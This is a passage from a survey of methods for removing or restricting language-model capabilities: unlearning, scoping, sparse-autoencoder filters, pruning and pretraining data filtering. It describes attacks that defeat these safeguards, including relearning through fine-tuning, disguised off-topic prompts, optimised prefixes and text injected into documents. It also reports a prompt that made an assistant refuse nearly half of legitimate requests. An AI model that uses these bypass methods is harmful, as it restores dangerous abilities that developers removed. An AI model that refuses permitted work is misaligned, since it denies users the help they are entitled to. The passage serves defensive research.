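Some failures need no attack. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, evaluated 15 methods on three datasets and found that unlearned models still recalled paraphrased answers and kept the target facts in their middle layers. Wang and colleagues illustrate what a thorough method should cover with the fact that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles. A model that has lost it should also fail if the question uses Charles's full name, if it runs in reverse and asks for William's father, or if it takes a further step and asks for the birthday of Charles's son. (A model may also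 work out lost facts through longer chains of inference from what it has kept.)

Their own method, PERMU, adds noise to the name in the question to find which answers depend on that name, then trains the model to make those answers less likely. They report improvements of up to 50% in forgetting the original facts and up to 41% in forgetting the implied ones.

The format of the test questions also affects how successful unlearning appears. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, unlearned 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War. After RMU, Google's Gemma-2-2B answered 7% of open-ended questions about a concept correctly, down from 52%. On questions with four answer choices, it still got 43% right, down from 73%. The model could often recognise an answer that it no longer produced, so a developer who checks only written answers will overestimate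 how well the unlearning worked.

### Why harmless fine-tuning brings knowledge back

Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples can undo unlearning. An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning restores knowledge when its topic is close to what the model lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) found a flaw in the benchmark behind this explanation. Its sets of related and unrelated text differed in size, so one pass through each gave different amounts of training. When every set was given the same number of training steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much knowledge as passages about Harry Potter did.

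They then used TOFU to compare the effects of fine-tuning on the same topic and fine-tuning on the same sentence form. The model had to forget ten invented authors, and they tested whether it could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth. One fine-tuning set contained other questions about the same authors. The second contained requests for full names in the same wording, but about different authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while fine-tuning on the second restored them within a few updates.

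This seems to happen because unlearning acts mostly on the wrong words. The answers to the full-name questions share a pattern, something like "The full name of the author is", and differ mainly in the details of each author. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the shared words and on the names separately, and found that unlearning had suppressed the shared words more. Fine-tuning on the same sentence pattern restores the shared words, and the model then gives the name again.

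This suggests a simple defence: paraphrase the forget set before unlearning so that no single pattern dominates. When Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this, the names no longer returned in models that had gone through at least 50 unlearning steps. The model also retained more knowledge about the other authors, with an average score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. Both scores are low, and most of this evidence comes from invented authors, which Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays suggest are an easy case.

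Recovery depends on which data the attacker has, as well as on sentence form. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared fine-tuning sets and found that, whatever the unlearning method, attackers recovered the most when they held some of the forgotten examples, and far less when they used indirect substitutes. A model that looked robust against an attacker with only retain data could return most of the forgotten content once the attacker also had forgotten examples.

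### Training against relearning

Xiao and colleagues explain the fragility through the geometry of activations. Across the forget set, activations vary a great deal along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly moves them along the few dominant directions, and these are also the directions that relearning restores first. From a linear approximation of training, Xiao and colleagues derive that the share of the change which relearning reverses along direction k is roughly

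1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. In their measurements, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along dominant directions.

Their defence, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before computing the loss, so most of the change has to happen along the minor ones. They also tested an earlier method by other researchers, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which removes the dominant directions from each training update. The table gives accuracy on V for Llama-3.1-8B before and after retraining on T.

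| Method | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0 | 57.6 |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8 | 28.7 → 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.3 → 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1 → 29.7 | 20.2 → 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 31.6 |

The score in the last row is close to the 25% expected from random guessing, and MMLU fell by less than one point. This is a large improvement on the results of 2024, but most of the improvement comes from CIR. Adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the biology score after relearning only from 49.8% to 48.7%. The number of directions subtracted also matters. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted only two for biology, the model recovered to 36.7%, which is worse than with CIR alone. They concentrated on relearning and left jailbreaks for later work.

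Suslik and colleagues found another gap in most methods, which leave the embeddings unchanged. Embeddings are the vectors that a model looks up for each word or part of a word before its layers run. EMBER, which they add to existing methods, subtracts the part of an embedding that belongs to the unwanted concept, so "Harry" loses its link to Hogwarts but can still refer to the prince. On Llama-3.1-8B, relearning brought accuracy back to 70% after RMU alone, but only to 47% with EMBER added. A version that also edits the MLP layers regained 6 points and ended at 35%. EMBER changed at most 174 entries of Llama's vocabulary, all of them for English text, so a question in another language, which is one of Casper's tests, might well get around it.

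Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, treats the attacker's fine-tuning as a small disturbance ε to the weights and trains for the worst one:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

The limit ρ sets the largest change to the weights that the training accounts for. If forgetting survives every small change to the weights, a little fine-tuning shouldn't undo it. But an attacker can exceed ρ by training for longer.

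### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

All these methods start from weights that contain the knowledge. Lee and colleagues showed that this matters using a model of 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean. They trained it to imitate an oracle model that had seen only English until their outputs almost matched, so the unlearning was nearly perfect judged by behaviour. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the imitator learned it much faster than the oracle.

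Next they trained a model with random weights to imitate the same oracle. It produced the same outputs but learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. So two models can behave alike and differ greatly in what knowledge an attacker can bring back. A model that starts from random weights can learn only from its teacher's outputs.

In practice a developer has no oracle, a model whose training data never included the skill, since anyone who could train one would use it. Lee and colleagues therefore made a teacher by applying an ordinary unlearning method (gradient difference, entropy maximisation or RMU) to the original model, then trained a fresh model on the teacher's outputs. The fresh models resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as an oracle.

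The quality of the teacher limits the quality of the distilled model. A second experiment aimed to remove a model's ability to multiply and divide while keeping its ability to add and subtract. After entropy maximisation, the model had 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones, compared with 62% and 6.8% after RMU. The model distilled from the RMU teacher was also less robust than the one distilled from the entropy maximisation teacher.

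Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. The damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where θ is the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β scales the noise and α runs from 0 to 1. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 none of the old weights remain. The developer then trains the damaged model on the unlearned model's outputs until it performs well again. More damage gives more protection and costs more to repair. At its strongest setting in these small experiments, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs a decision about every document.

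The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B and tried seven kinds of relearning on the WMDP questions. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but it lowered the MMLU score by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They think the results were weaker because they did too little repair training, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A large developer could afford more repair training, particularly if it already distils its models to make them cheaper to run.

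### Tests by other researchers

A defence that does well in its developers' own tests often does worse when others test it. One example is *representation noising*, which scrambles a model's activations for harmful text to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Deeb and Roger obtained a protected model from its developers, tried a wide range of training settings, and recovered as much as they could by fine-tuning the original model.

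| Method | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Deeb and Roger; Łucki and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues; Suslik and colleagues | Much or nearly all of the knowledge returned |
| NPO | Łucki and colleagues; Yoon and colleagues | More robust than RMU on WMDP, but much still returned |
| Entropy maximisation | Lee and colleagues | The skill returned quickly |
| Representation noising | Deeb and Roger; Lee and colleagues | Failed under thorough or long fine-tuning |
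| SAM | Lee and colleagues; Xiao and colleagues; Suslik and colleagues | Weakened under long fine-tuning; small and inconsistent gains; no gain |
| CIR | Xiao and colleagues | Much less returned than without it |

The third SAM result partly reflects a mismatch, because SAM is meant for methods that update all of a model's weights, and the methods of Suslik and colleagues don't. The figures for PERMU, paraphrased forget sets, MCU, EMBER and UNDO come from the teams that proposed them, so they should be treated with more caution than the result for CIR.

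A model can also resist relearning because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. With RMU, accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions rose by 27 points on average. Some of the other versions recovered little, but only because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Reports of low recovery should therefore include a measure of general ability.

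A good score before an attack is also weak evidence that an unlearning method will withstand it. On one TOFU test, *BLADE* (2026) reports a combined score of 0.97 for its new method and 0.83 for the next best, PDU. Both methods did worse after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. Because that attack reteaches the facts it tests, it can't distinguish suppression from removal, but it does show that the facts could be restored with little training.

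### What unlearning gives against each adversary

Unlearning helps most against someone who can only send prompts. RMU brings scores on ordinary questions about the removed knowledge close to chance with little loss elsewhere, and unlike a filter it can't be switched off separately from the model. However, paraphrased questions can still elicit some of the knowledge, and an optimised prefix can recover much of it. Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find their prefixes, but the prefixes are ordinary text that anyone can paste into a prompt. A hospital that uses a model with published weights is therefore more exposed than one whose provider keeps the weights private.

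Someone who can supply documents can bring in the missing facts. The model can still read, so the remaining protection depends largely on how well it can use the new material. RMU may interfere with this, since a paper on a forbidden subject could make the model produce the same gibberish as a question about it. An outsider might therefore be able to disable the hospital's assistant by hiding such text in a referral letter. Removal is more useful against hidden commands, because they can't make the assistant use an attack skill it doesn't have. Suppressing a skill gives less assurance, because the injected text might also revive it.

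Suppression gives very little protection against someone who holds the weights, as the ten harmless examples showed. CIR and distillation make the knowledge harder to recover, and in the best case the attacker has to teach the model almost from the beginning. That is a real obstacle for a person without the data or the expertise, but not for a well-equipped laboratory. Shankar and colleagues judge that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, which would leave the model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set. In their judgment, none of the three families of methods they review achieves this.

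A customer who fine-tunes through a provider's interface is easier to stop from restoring unlearned knowledge, but screening the training examples by topic isn't enough. Yoon and colleagues restored unlearned names by fine-tuning on questions about other people. The provider would have to repeat its tests, and possibly the unlearning, after every customer's fine-tuning run.

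## Fine-tuning a model for one deployment

Developers building a product usually fine-tune a general model on examples of the job it will do, whereas unlearning starts with a list of what the model should lose. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that developers typically make a model for one field this way and seldom train one from scratch. The hospital could fine-tune a model on a few thousand past messages from patients and its clerks' replies.

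The tuned model might write better replies about appointments. It might also learn to refuse other requests, or lose the ability to write malware and explain virology. Least privilege requires that loss of ability, but refusal is easily mistaken for it because a model that declines to write code and a model that can't write code give similar replies. Fine-tuning is good at improving a model's work and fairly good at teaching it to refuse, but it seldom removes other skills.

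### Declining other requests

The easiest way to keep an assistant on its job is to describe the job in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context window. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works without fine-tuning. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting prompt injection, and a standard refusal. They then asked every assistant 3,351 factual questions from MMLU that had nothing to do with its job. In a harder version, another model reworded each question to look like part of the job without changing its content. The table gives results in English.

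| Model | On-topic requests accepted (%) | Plain off-topic questions refused (%) | Disguised off-topic questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

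Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the best commercial models of 2025 came close to a perfect score. But Lei and colleagues got GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a programming question outside their job by disguising it further. One failure could also lead to more. After Llama-3.3 70B, set up as a human resources helper, answered a single disguised question, its refusal rate on plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%.

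Following each user message with a reminder to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt helped some models a great deal. It raised Llama-3.3's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85%. But the same reminder cut the share of on-topic requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 97% to 57%, so a hospital using that assistant would turn away almost half of its patients' legitimate questions.

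Fine-tuning can make refusals more reliable. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models of seven or eight billion parameters on 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to refuse. The models learned to answer accepted requests correctly and to reply "I cannot answer that" to all others. In one experiment, where the permitted work was a mix of classification and text generation, models given only a system prompt refused 70% of off-topic requests of kinds included in the training data and 42% of other kinds. Circuit breaking, which turns a model's activations away from their original values, raised these figures to 100% and 79%. Fine-tuning on example answers worked best when the requests to refuse were varied. This fine-tuning also raised the average score on the permitted work to 0.46, compared with 0.25 with a system prompt.

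Both of these studies count refusals, so they can't show whether the model could still have done the work it refused. *Scoping LLMs*, by Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, scored the answers instead. They tried to limit two small Llama 3.2 models to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and tested them on MMLU. Prompts either changed the scores little or lowered them in every subject. Fine-tuning, which began by setting a random 10% of the weights to zero, lowered the smaller model's scores in other subjects by only a little over 5%.

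A classifier that read the model's activations and blocked whatever it classified as off-topic did much better. Scores outside science fell to 5% or less, while science scores fell by 6.5% in the larger model and 18% in the smaller one. The classifier was trained and tested on different MMLU questions, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would block disguised requests. The model behind the classifier also kept all its knowledge of history and law.

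### Why the other skills remain

Fine-tuning on a job lowers the loss

L(θ) = E[−log π_θ(y|x)]

where the average runs over the job's requests x and the desired replies y. Requests of other kinds don't appear in this formula. Training changes a weight only to the extent that the change makes the desired replies more likely, and a skill that the job never uses contributes almost no error to correct. If the examples include refusals, training does affect how the model replies to off-topic requests. But the model can satisfy those examples by recognising such a request and producing a stock sentence. Dismantling its ability to write code would hardly lower the loss any further.

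In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small models to see whether this happens. They trained a model to count how often a letter occurs in a string, mostly the letter a, and then fine-tuned it to count b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so the model could find the right answer by counting a and adding one. Models with little earlier training on b tended to learn this shortcut. Such a model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old skill and g is a small added step that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

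Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the tuned model count a's again and worsened its performance on b's. A simple probe could also recover the number of a's from the model's internal layers. When Jain and colleagues retrained tuned models on the original task, the skill returned within 100 to 3,000 steps, depending on the model's earlier training. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and did so only at a higher learning rate.

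They repeated the experiment with models that write simple children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists, were trained to stop, and were then trained to write them again. Some had never really stopped, so the fairest comparison is between models that started this last stage at the same level. Two of the tuned models started with twists in 12% of their stories and reached 56% and 44% after 30 steps. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% after 30 steps, though it had caught up by 3,000. The percentages fluctuate between checks, so small differences mean little, but the tuned models relearned faster overall.

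These models were small and their tasks artificial, and a higher learning rate altered the old skills more. Still, the finding agrees with relearning tests, in which unlearned models quickly recover knowledge. When a developer tunes a model with a LoRA adapter, as Yunis and colleagues did, the old skills certainly survive, because detaching the adapter restores the general model.

### Longer training

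A much longer run of fine-tuning can destroy skills. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six equivalent expansions, somewhat like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The other three expansions soon fell from half of the models' output to almost none. But when one of them appeared in the context, the models still interpreted it correctly and predicted the continuation about as well as possible. They lost this ability only after many times more training.

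Luo and colleagues explain the gap by how updates add up. With Adam, a common training algorithm, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, however large or small the gradient is. If the updates keep pointing the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their direction is random they partly cancel, and it moves only about η√t. To move a weight by a distance d therefore takes about

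- d/η steps under a steady push
- (d/η)² steps under random drift

Suppression of the deleted expansions followed the first formula at all three learning rates that Luo and colleagues tried, and the loss of understanding followed the second. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore makes suppression ten times slower but the loss of understanding a hundred times slower. In another test, they changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing against expansions that were already unlikely. Understanding faded just as before, which suggests that the cause was noise in the updates rather than continued pressure against the expansions.

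The same pattern appeared in a model that had learned English and French. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100. For a while, French came back immediately if they returned it to the training data. After roughly step 100, the model's internal representation of French began to deteriorate, and it relearned the language much less easily. Larger models tuned to write code in a particular format suppressed a skill before losing it only in some cases.

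So a developer could in principle erase unused skills by training for long enough. But drift can erode skills the deployment rarely needs as well as those it should not have. Few messages about appointments mention chest pain, so a long run of tuning might weaken the model's response to chest pain along with its knowledge of virology. Luo and colleagues could prevent the loss by adding a penalty that pulls the weights back towards their original values, but that would protect the unwanted skills too.

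Even ordinary fine-tuning makes a model lose some general ability, as Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) note in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Developers mostly treat this loss as a defect. Tang and colleagues address it by showing the tuned model's answer to the original model, which then writes its own answer. Across 19 pairs of models, this kept general performance within 2.2 percentage points of the original's on average. *HyperRepair* (2026) instead recovers general skills by adding a separate pathway beside the tuned weights, which stay fixed.

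Neither method shows whether the tuned weights still held the lost skills, because the original model or the added pathway could have supplied them. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Models that had learned mathematics from repeated solutions seemed to lose it in later fine-tuning, but it returned after training that covered only the format of answers, which can't have taught them mathematics again. If the original model is public, it is even easier for an attacker to download that and ignore the tuned version.

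### Sparse autoencoder filters

A developer can filter what a model computes on each request instead of changing what it has learned. In the 2025 MIT thesis *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, Hernandez argues for allow-list scoping, which Casper called passive, because developers can't anticipate every attack or unwanted skill. Hernandez considers this kind of scoping underexplored as a way of editing a model's weights or activations after training, and proposes doing it with filters made from sparse autoencoders.

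A sparse autoencoder addresses the problem that a model seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to many concepts, so switching off a single neuron rarely removes a single concept. The autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary:

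z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

The first line turns h into a long list z. Each number in z gives the strength of one dictionary entry, called a feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original vector. Training adjusts the matrices W_e and W_d and the constants b_e and b_d to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The first term makes the rebuilt vector accurate. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps most features at zero. Many features then correspond to something a person can name, such as a programming language or a type of medical complaint.

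An allow-list filter could use the autoencoder in the following way:

1. Run the model on many examples of the permitted job and record which features become active.
2. Put those features on the allow-list.
3. On every later request, compute z, set all other features to zero, rebuild the activation and pass it to the next layer.

In the hospital's model, features for dates, clinics and symptoms would stay on, while features for exploit code or viral proteins would be off. The developer wouldn't need to know those features in advance or predict how an attacker might word a request. This is the advantage over training on example refusals, where the results depend on how varied the examples are.

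Hernandez found that the filters improved safety compared with LoRA fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but concluded that they left room for improvement. One likely difficulty is that the rebuilt activation never exactly matches the original. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that inserting such reconstructions into a model significantly raises its prediction error, even with every feature left on. A filter would therefore make the model's predictions worse before it blocked anything. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the language model with LoRA so that it works better with the autoencoder in place.

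A developer could also add the leftover, h − ĥ, back after filtering. That would avoid most of the damage, but it would let through whatever the dictionary had failed to capture, which is a serious gap in an allow-list. Features can also overlap between jobs. A model may use some of the same features to read a patient's account of an infection and to answer a question about making one worse, so a filter that allows the first job would partly allow the second.

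Experiments that use features to strengthen refusals have had mixed results. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified the features behind refusal, which made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but worse at general tasks. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, chose features more selectively, by comparing a model's activations for the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak. Across four models and twelve attacks, their method balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as other defences. Careful selection may therefore reduce the harm to general performance, although a method that targets jailbreaks is closer to a block-list than to what Hernandez proposed.

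Like any other filter, this one does nothing against someone who holds the weights.

### Building a smaller model for the job

A developer could instead build a smaller model that has only the knowledge and skills the job needs. Michaud and colleagues studied why this is difficult. They first considered whether a narrow skill can require broad training.

Researchers gave small networks strings that included 64 random bits and asked whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Four simple tasks used four positions each, and a combined task used all sixteen. Of 40 networks trained on the simple and combined tasks together, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples, compared with none of the 40 trained only on the combined task. This is probably because a network that also trains on the simple tasks can solve those first and then combine the four answers, which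 is much easier than finding the pattern in sixteen positions directly.

Michaud and colleagues call this task contrived and point out that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text. Still, understanding a patient's message probably depends on many simpler language skills, and a few thousand messages about appointments are unlikely to teach them all.

The alternative is to start from a general model and cut away the rest. Pruning deletes parts of a network, such as neurons, in order of how little the job depends on them. For each neuron g, Michaud and colleagues measured

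s_g = |E[L(θ) − L(θ without g)]|

which is how much the average loss on the job changes when they remove that neuron. They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first and then trained briefly on the job to repair the damage. In networks that had learned two unrelated groups of tasks, they pruned as hard as they could without losing the first group, and could often still recover some of the second. The two groups shared neurons. How much they shared varied with the random starting weights, and sometimes pruning did separate them.

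An extra penalty during training made the separation more reliable. It is the sum of the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors:

λ Σ_g ‖θ_g‖

Because each neuron adds to the total as a unit, training tends to shrink whole unneeded neurons to zero instead of making every weight slightly smaller. In the network Michaud and colleagues used to demonstrate this, the ability to do the unwanted tasks did not come back at any level of pruning.

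They also made small language models for Python code. They made some by pruning Llama-3.2-1B and retraining it on Python files. They trained the others from random weights on the same kind of files, either directly or by distillation from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given size and amount of data, the pruned models predicted Python best. But after moderate retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring ones, so the scores don't identify a separate group of neurons for Python, if Llama has one.

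Michaud and colleagues tested these language models only on Python, so nobody knows how much else the pruned ones could still do. *FineScope* (2025) likewise aims for strong performance within a field. It uses a sparse autoencoder to pick suitable examples from a large text collection, then uses those examples to guide pruning and further training. A relearning test that compares a pruned model with an oracle trained only on Python would show whether pruning removes skills.

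Training from random weights is more expensive but may be safer for least privilege, as it was in Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments. But even a model trained only on Python files would learn some English and other subjects, because programmers write comments and build software for many fields.

How far this can go depends partly on where a large model's general ability comes from, which Michaud and colleagues leave open. If it is a large collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to transfer the useful ones into a competent narrow model. If it comes from one unified method of reasoning, a narrow model may never be as good at its job as a general one.

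### Specialised models and approved users

GPT-6 Cyber and the approval tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic give approved users extra skill or extra help, but they don't remove any skills from the general models. Restricting access to a model works only as well as the provider's checks, while a model that really lacks a skill can't supply it even to someone who gets past those checks.

A buyer can't tell from a product's name which kind of restriction it has. An "appointments-only" model offered to the hospital could be a general model with a system prompt, one that has learned to refuse, or a smaller model that never learned to program. All three might decline to write code during a demonstration, so the hospital should ask for a relearning test on programming, with an oracle for comparison.

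## Filtering the training data so the knowledge is never learned

A developer can use data filtering to try to build an oracle, a model that never had the unwanted skill, by removing every document about a subject and training a model from random weights on the rest. The oracle is the standard for unlearning and other methods that use less compute, because it has no suppressed knowledge for an attacker to bring back. But real filters misclassify some documents, and a developer has to apply them before training the model.

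*Deep Ignorance* tested this on hazardous biology. Kyle O'Brien led the filtering and training, and Stephen Casper, who had proposed scoping two years earlier, led the attacks on the finished models.

### A keyword list and a classifier

The team started with 15,231 research papers from the forget set for WMDP's biology questions. They had a language model pick out scientific terms that seldom occur in ordinary text, and dropped terms that were also common in general biology. This left a list of 6,178 terms. The filter then worked in two stages:

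1. A program searched every document for the terms. A document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain hazardous biology. The filter removed a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, a threshold low enough to remove many harmless documents too.

More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, which kept the amount of computation low. Even with both stages applied to all the data, filtering used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

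The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first phase used 500 billion tokens from the web, and the second used 50 billion that included many more scientific papers. A "strong" filter removed every document with two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

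| Accuracy (%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, stricter version | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, without seeing the choices together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

Random guessing scores 25% on all three tests. The filtered models scored near that when they couldn't compare the choices, and higher when they saw all four, perhaps because they could still rule out unlikely answers. To check that the filtered models weren't just unfamiliar with multiple-choice tests, the team trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on almost 100,000 such questions. Each model's score rose by only about two points.

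The unfiltered model was already weak. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger, scores 64.6% on the stricter test. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about filtering a model that would otherwise know the subject well.

### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the papers in the forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted the attack at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. Filtering therefore has a clear advantage over unlearning, which fine-tuning on ten harmless examples can largely reverse.

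Still, running 10,000 steps is not much of an obstacle in itself. One attack took about 17 hours on two processors, roughly 0.2% of the processor time needed to train the model. The team accepts that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands, but expects good training data to be harder to get. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 making the WMDP datasets and questions, though a laboratory that already has the right papers would have less trouble assembling training data.

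Other researchers measure how much text a filtered model needs before it predicts writing on the subject as well as an unfiltered model does. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model on Wikipedia without its biology articles. The model needed 85 million tokens to catch up, compared with 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology with RMU. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed the most medical fifth of a collection of web text and trained a billion-parameter model on the rest. That model caught up on medical papers after only 100,000 tokens, about the length of one book.

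The two results differ by a factor of several hundred, so resistance must depend heavily on the data, the model and the attacker's settings. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker use whichever settings worked fastest. Their measure also isn't directly comparable to the test scores in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model may learn to predict the wording of medical papers before it can answer medical questions.

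Their main finding is that a developer can strengthen filtering by also training against the subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about twenty times as many as with filtering alone, and lost little general ability. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training raised the figure only to 0.15 million.

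The *Deep Ignorance* team tried adding deliberately false biology papers to the training data, but this had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) later retested their models and argues that a lack of information in the weights doesn't guarantee resistance to tampering.

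### Supplying the knowledge in a document

Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its context window. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each based on the abstract of a paper in the forget set. The models answered the questions once without the abstract and once with it in the context window. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract.

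The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The result therefore shows that the filtered models could find an answer in a technical text. It doesn't show whether they could do something new with that text, which is Casper's harder open-book test. The team also points out that an attacker who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model might add little. This is less reassuring if the attacker needs the model to explain the paper.

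Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts a model's processing of text on the forbidden subject. Models trained with it often failed to give the right answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made it more resistant to prompts containing 16 worked examples and to attacks on its internal activations.

The combination failed when the team fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts. No defence they tested withstood this staged attack. Fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, so the filtered model could read normally again.

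A filtered model can still use documents it is given, which can be an advantage for a provider that keeps its weights private. The team suggests giving the model access to a database of dual-use papers only when it is serving trusted users.

### Anthropic's experiment and larger models

Anthropic tried filtering material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes training pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

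By the same calculation, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half the model's advantage over guessing, though on a different set of questions. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning restored the knowledge, and they describe the size of their models only as "medium".

Their comparison of classifiers also shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written rules about what to flag, sorted artificial test documents most accurately. But when they used it to recheck documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect that the artificial documents were too different from real training documents to predict how well the filter would work.

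Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. When they removed whole documents, the largest filtered models predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after about 1/30 of normal training. When they removed only the medical words and phrases, this fell to about 1/7,000. It isn't clear how well filtering works on much larger models.

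But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss, a family of open models that includes one with about 120 billion parameters. The filter may have been the cause, rather than the larger size of the models. Such results are hard to compare because developers often don't publish how much data they removed.

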